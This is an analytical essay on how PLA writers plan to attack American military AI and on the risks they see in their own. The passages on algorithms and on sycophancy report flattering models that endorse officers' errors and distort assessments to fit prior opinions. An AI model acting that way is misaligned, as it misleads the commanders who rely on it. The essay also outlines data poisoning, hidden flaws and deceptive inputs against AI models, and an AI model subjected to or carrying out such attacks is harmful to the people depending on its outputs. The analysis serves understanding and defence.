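An attacker who half-disables one link prevents almost half the strikes without sinking a ship. But the last two rows show that spare links restore most of the lost strikes if they are independent. Two radios that use the same satellite count as one link. If AI leads to wider use of the decentralized networks that Jia and Wang expected, system destruction will become harder.

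Speed creates a second weakness. In May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily listed the time from observing to acting in recent wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time for armed drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. A ten-minute interruption hardly matters in a three-day cycle but doubles the length of a ten-minute one. A fast force also has less time to notice that a report is false. The list probably compares different tasks, such as planning a day of air strikes and carrying out one drone strike, so it is a better guide to PLA beliefs than to the real change in speed.

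PLA authors have applied this thinking to AI for several years. In 2019 Li Minghai of China's National Defense University wrote that war was moving from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition" (reported in The Washington Times, 2019). In March 2021 a PLA Daily essay on precision strikes proposed using AI to identify the core of an enemy's command system. Its author credited big data with finding Osama bin Laden, though most accounts emphasize the years spent tracing a courier.

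The fullest proposal is in an article on "counter-AI operations" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which PLA Daily published on May 20, 2025. In *PLA Watch #5*, Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) count it among seven pieces on data that the newspaper ran that month. They say its premise is that adversaries such as the United States will rely heavily on AI. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, and Tye Graham describe what is evidently the same article in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). They say the article recommends attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

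### Data and sensors

In April 2021 a PLA Daily contributor recalled how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy in 1944 by sending twice as many scouting aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropping twice the tonnage of bombs on Calais. The contributor expected such deception to spread from people to machines, since autonomous weapons will choose their targets from data, but was mainly warning Chinese officers not to be fooled themselves.

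Kang and Li turned the same idea into a method of attack. As Singer and Graham summarize it, the method is to feed the opponent junk and corrupted data and make vehicles look like something else to its sensors. Singer and Graham also describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force, which plays the enemy, used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what seemed to be the Red Force's artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them. By the time the controllers stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half its fire units.

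The explanation came from the Red commander, who had every reason to praise the ruse, and nobody outside the PLA knows how Blue's software compares with American software. But even a decoy that fools an enemy only briefly can use up a missile, and the war in Iran showed how quickly American forces can run short of their best munitions. A January 2026 People's Daily article on AI in electronic warfare also says that an opponent wastes its fire on decoys while the real forces exploit gaps in its defenses, according to a summary by Chinascope, an English-language digest of Chinese media.

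The obvious defense is to compare readings from several kinds of sensor, because a decoy that fools a camera may still have the wrong radar signature or give off too little heat. According to Singer and Graham, Chinese companies already advertise camouflage meant to work against cameras, radar and heat sensors. Such products cost more than a painted dummy, so better sensors would at least make deception more expensive.

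### Communications, satellites and computers

One of the May 2025 PLA Daily pieces argued that the PLA must understand an enemy's reconnaissance and communications platforms to defeat its kill chains. Another, according to Morris and colleagues, recommended measuring the enemy's vulnerabilities and modeling what it might do. Both treat communications as a target to study in advance and attack at its weakest point.

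The best PLA evidence on satellites comes from purchase requests. Probasco and colleagues found one for AI-enabled tools to detect and interfere with satellite communication signals, and several for algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit. They caution that the Chinese word for "target" (目标) in such documents can just mean an object to observe, and that some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The interference request is much harder to explain as research.

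In a war over Taiwan, American forces would be fighting thousands of kilometers from home and would need satellites for much of their communication. PLA units on the mainland could use buried cables and ground radars, so China would lose less if both sides lost their satellites. But it would still lose a lot, because without satellites the PLA would struggle to find an American carrier before the carrier's aircraft were in range.

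According to Singer and Graham, Kang and Li propose two ways to attack computing power. One is to strike data centers and their connections physically or through cyberattacks. The other is to flood the battlefield with so much electronic noise that the enemy's computers use up their capacity processing it.

Flooding is more practical than striking data centers. It exploits the limited bandwidth and the trouble with false reports that Li and Zheng saw in JADC2. Striking a data center on American soil would risk a much wider war and might not stop the software, since units can run some models on their own machines.

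### Algorithms

PLA authors know that algorithms are fragile because they worry about their own. In May 2020, a PLA Daily contributor listing the risks of using AI in war wrote that algorithms built on big data remain very fragile when someone poisons the data, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 study in which PLA researchers cataloged ways to attack AI models, including corrupting their training data, planting hidden flaws, and feeding a finished model misleading inputs.

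These attacks would be difficult to carry out. An attacker who wants to corrupt a military model needs access to training data that the Pentagon tries to protect. Misleading a finished model is easier if the attacker knows how it fails, but that is hard to learn without testing it. The attacker also may not find out whether the attack worked until the war begins. By then the Pentagon may have retrained or replaced the model, as it set out to do with Claude in 2026 for unrelated reasons. The Pentagon also uses models from several companies, so a flaw in one won't necessarily affect the others.

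Some PLA commentators suggest a simpler method, which is to maneuver in ways the enemy's software does not predict. This needs no access to the enemy's networks, and it may work best early in a war, before the Americans have data on how PLA units behave.

### The judgment of commanders and publics

The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for operations that target people's perception, judgment and will, including those of soldiers, civilians and leaders. Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that PLA authors treat the minds of national leaders and commanders as part of the battlefield.

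Cognitive domain operations are prominent in PLA writing but do not dominate it. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Koichiro Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of the 132 that mentioned intelligentization, 14 dealt with applying AI to cognitive domain operations, compared with 40 on military decisions and 27 on unmanned weapons. Some of the writers compared information to ammunition that has to suit its target. They proposed using people's browsing and shopping records to choose audiences, as Western companies do for advertising.

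PLA writers quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine wanted to "destroy the image of the government, change the standpoint of the people" and overthrow the regime. The analyst Josh Baughman said in 2023 that China could already produce fake news and video on the necessary scale. The purchase requests show continuing interest. One is for a deepfake system that would gather material in at least ten languages, and another is for a platform to simulate how public opinion spreads and changes online.

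*Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), from the American policy organization SCSP, warns of a large gap between PLA doctrine on cognitive warfare and what the PLA can do. Producing many fake videos doesn't ensure that they change minds, and a planner can't measure that effect the way he can count the radios a jammer has silenced. PLA authors can therefore easily overstate what such videos can achieve.

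Attacks on commanders may be more useful than attacks on publics. A commander whose software has mistaken decoys for missile launchers may hesitate to trust it later, when it is right, so a single successful deception could slow many decisions. A PLA Daily essay, which People's Daily Online carried on December 3, 2026, says that human wisdom is irreplaceable in war and that strengthening it is the answer to the challenge of algorithms. Officers who believe this have a good reason to target the enemy's commanders.

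### Cheap mass

The PLA is interested in cheap unmanned weapons partly because they could strike the same links. A July 2021 PLA Daily essay listed "system nodes" among the targets of unmanned forces, along with troops and other vital targets. It cited the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used scout, attack and suicide drones against Armenian air defenses and ground forces.

Swarms appeal to PLA authors because they could be hard to paralyze. Writers in Takagi's survey compare them to flocks of birds and colonies of bees, in which many simple individuals produce complex behavior without a leader. Such a swarm would have no headquarters for an enemy to hit. The PLA sometimes tries to buy more conventional systems. Probasco and colleagues found a request for one that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and an enemy could jam its link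 to the aircraft.

Some PLA Daily writers argue that groups of unmanned underwater vehicles could take control of deep water and attack surface targets from below, allowing a weaker navy to challenge a stronger one. This would suit China, which worries about American submarines and has asked industry for many tools to detect them. But radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and underwater sound carries little data, so the machines would have to act largely on their own.

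The argument from cost is that the defender runs out of money first. PLA authors seldom give prices, but American figures allow a rough comparison. By The New York Times's count, American forces fired more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors in Iran, at more than $4 million each. The Pentagon's Replicator program would have paid an average of $500,000 per drone if its initial $1 billion had bought 2,000. If the attacker's drones cost that much, a defender who fires one Patriot at each drone spends at least eight times as much as the attacker. The 1,200 interceptors cost at least $4.8 billion, which would buy 9,600 drones at that price.

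This ratio makes defense look less worthwhile than it is because it leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. If a drone has a one-in-ten chance of destroying its target, a $4 million interceptor that stops it is worth firing whenever the target is worth more than $40 million, and a warship is worth far more than that. The stronger argument for using large numbers of cheap drones is that the defender runs out of interceptors and the remaining drones get through.

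The defender can also use cheaper weapons. The July 2021 essay conceded that forces fighting drones have a fairly wide range of tools, both expensive and cheap. A drone that can fly the roughly 3,000 kilometers from China to Guam also costs more than one that only has to cross the Taiwan Strait. Cheap American and Taiwanese drones could likewise attack a Chinese invasion fleet, which would be an expensive, concentrated target.

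Fielding a swarm also requires changes beyond manufacturing. In June 2026, a PLA Daily article described building unmanned forces as a complete restructuring of technology, operational theory, organization and thinking.

### First-class armies design wars

PLA authors like to say that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. In June 2019 a PLA Daily contributor wrote that to design a war, an army judges what form war is taking, predicts which wars it may have to fight, works out how to win them, develops a concept for fighting them, and decides what forces the concept requires. The contributor quoted Mao Zedong's 1938 warning that an army without such predictions can only follow a war around in circles.

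In Takagi's account, designing a war requires foresight and asymmetry. Asymmetry means finding the enemy's weaknesses and using one's own strengths against them, so even a very expensive missile can be asymmetric if it threatens something the enemy can't protect. This search for weaknesses is older than the interest in AI. Wang Pengcheng, writing in a Taiwanese military journal, says the PLA has looked for American vulnerabilities to exploit since the 1990s, when it began studying the American Revolution in Military Affairs.

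Some authors expect a new form of war to make old problems disappear. Takagi found one such argument in PLA Daily, an analogy to London in the early twentieth century, where manure from 300,000 horses was a serious problem until cars replaced carriages. Takagi answers with the example of 1920s theorists who believed that bombing alone could win wars. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and antiaircraft guns.

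In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi warned that American weapons could become the Maginot Line of the information age, a reference to the French fortifications that German tanks bypassed in 1940. The PLA would then win by thinking differently, even with worse equipment.

Counter-AI operations fit the maxim badly, because the PLA is preparing to disrupt a way of fighting that the Americans designed, which is what a second-class army does by the PLA's own standard. The approach may still be sensible, since an army that is behind can often break an opponent's system sooner than it can build a better one.

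### What the PLA would expose, and the replies

Kang and Li's three targets are also the three things the PLA most wants for itself. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that Chinese writers stress that data, algorithms and computing power are important to intelligent warfare. In February 2020, a PLA Daily article called on the PLA to build superiority in all three. The PLA's Information Support Force is working on a network that would fuse data from many units and create "dynamic kill networks", according to Defense One (2025). If it succeeds, the PLA will depend more on the kind of links it plans to cut in American forces.

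China's advantage in such a contest is partly temporary. The PLA has less to lose now because its systems are less integrated, which its officers complain about. By 2035, if modernization goes as planned, both sides could do each other similar damage, although China would still be fighting closer to home.

American and Taiwanese writers have proposed responding with similar attacks. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for an American doctrine that would include corrupting Chinese language models and exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a research center at West Point, proposes covertly corrupting adversaries' AI data. In a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei recommends using false data and decoys against the PLA's AI, which Chang fears could find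 Taiwanese forces that rely on concealment to survive. These pieces are roughly equivalent to signed essays in PLA Daily and don't show what a government has decided to do.

Washington has been working on defenses for years. Singer and Graham list GARD, a DARPA program to make models resist misleading inputs, and TrojAI, an intelligence research program to detect hidden flaws. The Pentagon also has guidance on continuous AI testing and a directive on autonomy in weapons. A research program can show that a defense is possible without putting it into a targeting system. Singer and Graham regard these efforts as building blocks but still want American units to face decoys in every major exercise, which suggests that they think many units are not ready.

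Some of the PLA's proposals would also interfere with its own operations. Noise that blocks American data links can disrupt a Chinese drone swarm in the same area, unless the drones can work without such links. In a 2025 article on generative AI and international security, Jia and Wang warned that AI-made propaganda could pollute information for a long time. The PLA has asked industry for software that predicts unrest and political tension from news and social media, and that software would have to use the same polluted information. The request for four different deepfake detection models suggests that at least one PLA unit has considered this problem.

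Decoys create far less conflict of this kind. An army can hide its launchers among dummies and still use AI to find the enemy's launchers, as long as its units know which of its own are real.

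## What risks do they see in relying on military AI?

PLA authors worry that military AI will learn from bad data, mislead the commanders who trust it, and act faster than people can control. They usually answer that a human commander must keep the final decision, and they seldom suggest slowing down. In public they say little about whether the PLA has enough capable commanders for that role, or whether its units give the software honest reports.

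### The warnings of 2023

Some American experts had suggested that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses. To check, Takagi reviewed PLA Daily's theory articles from 2023, of which 132, or about 36 percent, mentioned intelligentization. The use they discussed most was helping commanders make decisions. Situational awareness, with 10 articles, was the least common of the four main uses.

Chinese military analysts warned that unmanned weapons could escape control or start an unintended war, and that fighting could escalate by moving too fast for political leaders to control. They thought accidentally or deliberately biased training data could make a system malfunction. Some added that software has no empathy, doesn't understand the laws of war, and might kill innocent people indiscriminately.

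Several analysts wrote about language models such as ChatGPT. Because these models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, the analysts expected them to give only random answers on military subjects missing from that data. They also complained that the models could not recognize their own errors or update themselves in real time. Those two limits have eased since 2023, because newer models can look up fresh information and check their own work, but the lack of military data remains.

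Some authors saw a risk in the data used to train military AI. Image-recognition software usually learns from labeled examples, such as thousands of pictures that people have marked "tank" or "truck". Intercepted messages and reconnaissance images arrive without labels, and the enemy has mixed false ones in with the true. If someone labels a decoy as a tank, the software learns to make the same mistake. These authors therefore doubted that methods proven in speech recognition or self-driving cars, where deliberate deception is not a usual problem, would work as well in war.

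Some authors doubted that these limits would last and expected AI to take over military decisions in three stages. At first a commander would ask a model about similar past wars. Later the model would draft whole operational plans from the commander's guidance, and in the end AI would dominate battlefield decisions. They noted that AI had outscored 90 percent of the people who took the American bar exam, and concluded that it might well surpass most commanders. An exam has known answers and no enemy, so this is weak evidence about command.

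Takagi concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's limits but is pursuing it anyway, because the analysts think more data and larger models may produce abilities that today's software lacks. They thought ChatGPT had already shown this, so they warned against judging AI's potential by its current faults. They also expected AI to fight in ways that existing theory can't explain and to upgrade itself quickly.

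The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Takagi does not say how many of the 132 articles discussed dangers, or whether the people who listed them also promised a new form of war. The survey may cite an engineer worried about false labels alongside a theorist excited by ChatGPT, even if neither had considered the other's argument. The articles show that PLA officers could read about both the risks and the promise, but not that the PLA as an institution had weighed them and decided to take the risk.

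### Too much information and too much agreement

More recent PLA Daily articles describe how commanders can go wrong even when the software works as designed. On June 21, 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao criticized the pursuit of "precise command" for its own sake. They wrote that large amounts of information don't fully clear the fog of war and can create new kinds of fog. A commander may miss the moment to act while waiting for a complete picture, or may start directing every platoon visible on a screen, which stifles the initiative of junior officers. They wanted commanders to practice deciding with incomplete information.

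A PLA Daily article of November 5 argued that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command. Instead, it has embedded uncertainty in every link of the chain, in a less visible form. For example, a scout who reports "maybe four tanks, I couldn't see well" conveys doubt along with the number, but software that combines many such reports into one map symbol can hide that doubt from the person who has to decide.

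In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu described a June 9 article in the newspaper about AI models that cater to their users and even endorse blatant errors. Its author called this a "severe threat" and thought it far more dangerous in military affairs than in daily life, because armed forces are quickly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargames. A flattering model could reinforce an officer's prejudices, ignore alternatives and distort assessments to support a choice the officer had already made.

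The article traced the problem partly to human feedback. Developers often train a chat model by having people rate its answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

An example with invented numbers shows the harm. Suppose an officer is 70 percent sure that some launchers in a photograph are real, and asks a model that is right 80 percent of the time and hasn't been given the officer's opinion. If it agrees, the chance that the launchers are real rises to about 90 percent. Now suppose the model is biased toward the officer's opinion, and agrees with 95 percent of correct opinions and 80 percent of wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance only to about 73 percent. An officer who mistakes this model for an independent one believes the risk of firing at decoys is 10 percent, when it is really 27 percent.

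The June article describes a machine that too readily gives officers the answers they want, whereas *The Terminator*, which the defense ministry's spokesman had cited in March, is about machines that turn on people. The Spanish news site Qué! put this contrast in the headline of *El verdadero peligro de la IA según el ejército chino* (2026). The danger described in the article is harder to notice, because an officer who has just heard a welcome answer has little reason to check it.

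The June article called for action to protect PLA operations. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), about a study by the researcher Jonathan Kwik, describes better design and better training as remedies for the same problem. PLA writers had already proposed better training for a related problem. In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its data. It proposed training commanders to judge when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, partly by adding deception to simulations.

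Training helps most with errors that an officer can learn to spot. Flattery is harder to address this way because the officer's own opinion triggers it. Without needing better software, an officer could take the simple precaution of asking the model for its assessment before revealing an opinion, or having a second officer put the opposite view to it.

A more mundane risk is that soldiers will give sensitive details to ordinary chatbots. In July 2026, He Jialong and Chen Xin told PLA Daily's readers about a young soldier in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that the Central Military Commission also commands. Looking for a better training plan, the soldier was about to type the unit's test standards for a five-kilometer armed run into an AI app. A platoon leader stepped in and explained that such details could together reveal how hard the unit trains and how it grades its people.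 The soldier offered to delete the app, but the platoon leader said there was no need. The unit then handed out cards listing what to consider before asking an AI anything. The story ends as neatly as an official parable, but it does show that the force preferred to teach safe use rather than forbid the apps.

### The commander decides

The safeguard PLA authors mention most often is that a person must make the final decision and answer for it. Lim measured how often it appears, using the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used Chinese keywords to narrow these to about 57,000 articles dealing with AI, command or Party control, then identified themes by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it,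 to a human, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Most of the 3.4-fold rise comes from wider coverage of AI. If the share had stayed at 4.7 percent, the newspaper would have published about 117 such articles in 2025. Wider coverage explains about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and the increase in the share explains the other 36. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while the share of them affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly.

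The numbers are better evidence of a steady position than of growing alarm. That steadiness is still informative, because an institution losing interest in human command could have let the phrase fade as its enthusiasm for AI grew. The low share doesn't indicate disagreement, since an article about a new drone would not necessarily discuss who commands it.

Lim accepts that keyword counts can't replace a close reading or reveal what officers privately believe. Counting "human-in-the-loop" can also mislead, because PLA Daily often describes a progression from a human in the loop, who approves each action, to one on the loop, who watches and can intervene, and then to one out of the loop. A keyword search could count an article as affirming human authority when it describes how that authority will shrink.

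The analysts' main argument concerns responsibility. One wrote in 2025 that AI can't settle who holds authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A PLA Daily article of December 3, 2026 added that people understand complex situations and make value judgments, while algorithms are better at fast calculation and recognizing patterns.

The responsibility argument shows that someone must answer for a decision, and it would hold even if software made better decisions than every commander. It doesn't establish how much the accountable person really decides.

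"Human command" can mean two nearly opposite arrangements. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* relays a PLA Daily article of December 31, 2024, whose author preferred that human commanders plan creatively and machines carry out their plans under supervision. But the author also described machines that analyze data and suggest actions for a commander to approve, as decision-support systems do. The software then does much of the planning. Officers make the final decision in both arrangements, but an officer who devises a plan has to understand it, while one who picks from a list of options may not.

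### Can software make up for weak officers?

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul suspect that China's leaders, who distrust the military's chain of command, may use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. Lim argues that if AI is taking over from weak commanders, the leadership is imposing this against the military's stated position.

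These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the three American researchers describe what leaders may want and Lim describes what the military's newspaper says. Software can also compensate for a weak officer without taking away the officer's formal authority. An inexperienced colonel could have a program draft a plan and still decide whether to approve it, as PLA Daily requires.

Some PLA Daily authors come close to recommending this. In May 2021 a contributor wrote that decisions based purely on a commander's experience had become "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). In November 2026 Zhang and Meng went further, imagining a database of past wars, exercises and other operations that commanders could consult through a large model. The art of command would then no longer depend on the sudden insight of a few geniuses, and would become a shared resource that the system keeps improving. Zhang and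 Meng don't call PLA officers weak, and they leave judgment to people, but such a tool would help inexperienced commanders most.

Some writers in Takagi's survey expected AI to surpass most commanders, which is harder to fit into Lim's account. Lim's search terms concern authority and responsibility, so an article that predicted machines would be more capable, without discussing who should be in charge, would not count against the pattern. PLA Daily seems to hold, as a rule of command, that machines should not replace commanders, while letting its writers predict that software will do more and more of a commander's thinking.

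Lim also found that articles on this subject mention commanders, battlefields and chains of command more than 20 times as often as Party control. That could mean officers are defending their profession against software. It could also mean they are defending it against politicians, because calling experienced commanders indispensable is also an argument against removing them. Lim warns that the count measures only the language of the articles and can't show the purpose behind it.

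### Purges, false reports and training data

Xi has removed many such commanders. By mid-2026, five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, and full generals led only two of the theater commands, the Eastern and the Central. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and interim ones nearly half. Lim argues that this damages military AI as well as human command, in four steps:

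1. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear become afraid to report bad news.
2. They overstate their units' readiness and the results of their exercises.
3. Those reports become the data from which decision-support software learns and works.
4. The software returns the same false picture to the leadership, which trusts it more because it came from a machine.

Others had made parts of Lim's argument. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) blamed a system in which subordinates filter intelligence to please their leaders. Analysts Rob Pierce and Christopher Nye, whom Lim cites, expected the purges to produce inflated readiness reports and less honest assessments. Lim adds that the false reports also get into the software.

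The damage would be hard to repair with more data. If some units report slightly too many working launchers and others slightly too few, the errors partly cancel when software adds them up, but reports written out of fear all err in the same direction. If ten brigades each claim 90 working launchers and have 60, software will plan a strike around 900 launchers when there are 600. Adding reports from a hundred more dishonest brigades won't make the count more accurate.

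Inflated reports from a brigade can mislead software that plans logistics, assigns personnel or judges readiness, because it depends on what people report, but they won't harm a program that recognizes ships in radar images. Lim points out that leaders who wanted AI to compensate for commanders they distrust would most need the systems that rely on such reports.

PLA Daily covers the technical side of bad data thoroughly. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or handling of training data. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, much faster than coverage of AI in general, and another 71 articles appeared in the first half of 2026. Some authors warned that skewed data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. Others described systems with "high scores, low ability", which do well in tests that resemble their training and badly elsewhere.

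The newspaper also publishes between 50 and 70 articles a year that use terms for false or concealed reporting, and the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article among the 57,000 that connected the pressure of the purges with the data that military AI needs. Searches for several other word combinations found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws.

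Despite this silence, PLA officers may see the problem clearly. They may be unable to print it because they would have to name the chairman's campaign as a cause, in the newspaper of the commission he chairs. The leadership knows about at least part of the problem. According to Lim, the commission's new disciplinary regulations, from late 2025, warn units against pretending to be ready for war and making up training results. Whoever drafted that warning could easily guess that made-up results would also make software trained on them less reliable.

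Lim accepts that open sources can't settle this, but argues that the silence does harm either way, because an army can't debate or train against a problem it can't name in its own press. That goes too far. Public silence makes the problem harder to solve, but the PLA also has internal journals and classified meetings, and an engineer could add a check for suspicious readiness reports without mentioning purges.

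The first step of Lim's argument is also less certain than the rest. Purges can frighten officers into lying, but the new regulations presumably aim to deter this by punishing false reports. The outcome depends on whether officers are more afraid of admitting a failure or of inspectors catching them in a lie. PLA Daily published complaints about false reports before the commission lost most of its members, so the purges could at most have made an existing problem worse. Lim has no example of a false report that caused a PLA system to make an error, and outsiders are unlikely to get one.

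### Do these cautions count against the Pentagon?

Most of these risks apply to American forces as much as to Chinese ones. The Pentagon has given more than a million people access to commercial chatbots, and there is no obvious reason those models would flatter American officers less than Chinese ones. PLA authors could easily argue that the United States is moving too fast, but articles that make this argument are hard to find. Zhu and Cai, for example, write about commanders in general and never mention the United States.

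Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) makes the same argument from the American side. It accuses the Pentagon of rushing to deploy tools based on language models, and cites research suggesting that such tools can weaken human thought and communication. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that the US military had used AI for a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. A PLA author could have used the incident to support this argument, but the Chinese coverage came from Global Times, a civilian newspaper. The closest official statement is the Chinese defense ministry's warning in March about unrestricted military AI, which concerned control and accountability rather than haste.

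One likely reason is that calling the American pace reckless would invite Chinese readers to ask why the PLA should try to match it. In April, PLA Daily used the American campaign in Iran to urge faster adoption of AI. PLA authors do discuss the risks as ways to attack American systems. They propose using false data and decoys against those systems, and they worry about the same methods when they write about their own.

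These cautions may imply a larger American advantage. If AI is only as good as its data and the officers who supervise it, it will help most in a military with recent records of real operations and commanders who have learned when to doubt its output. The United States has more such records and commanders than China. PLA authors who stress these conditions seldom make that comparison, although Kuang Lasheng came close when crediting the speed of American AI in Iran to years of intelligence work.
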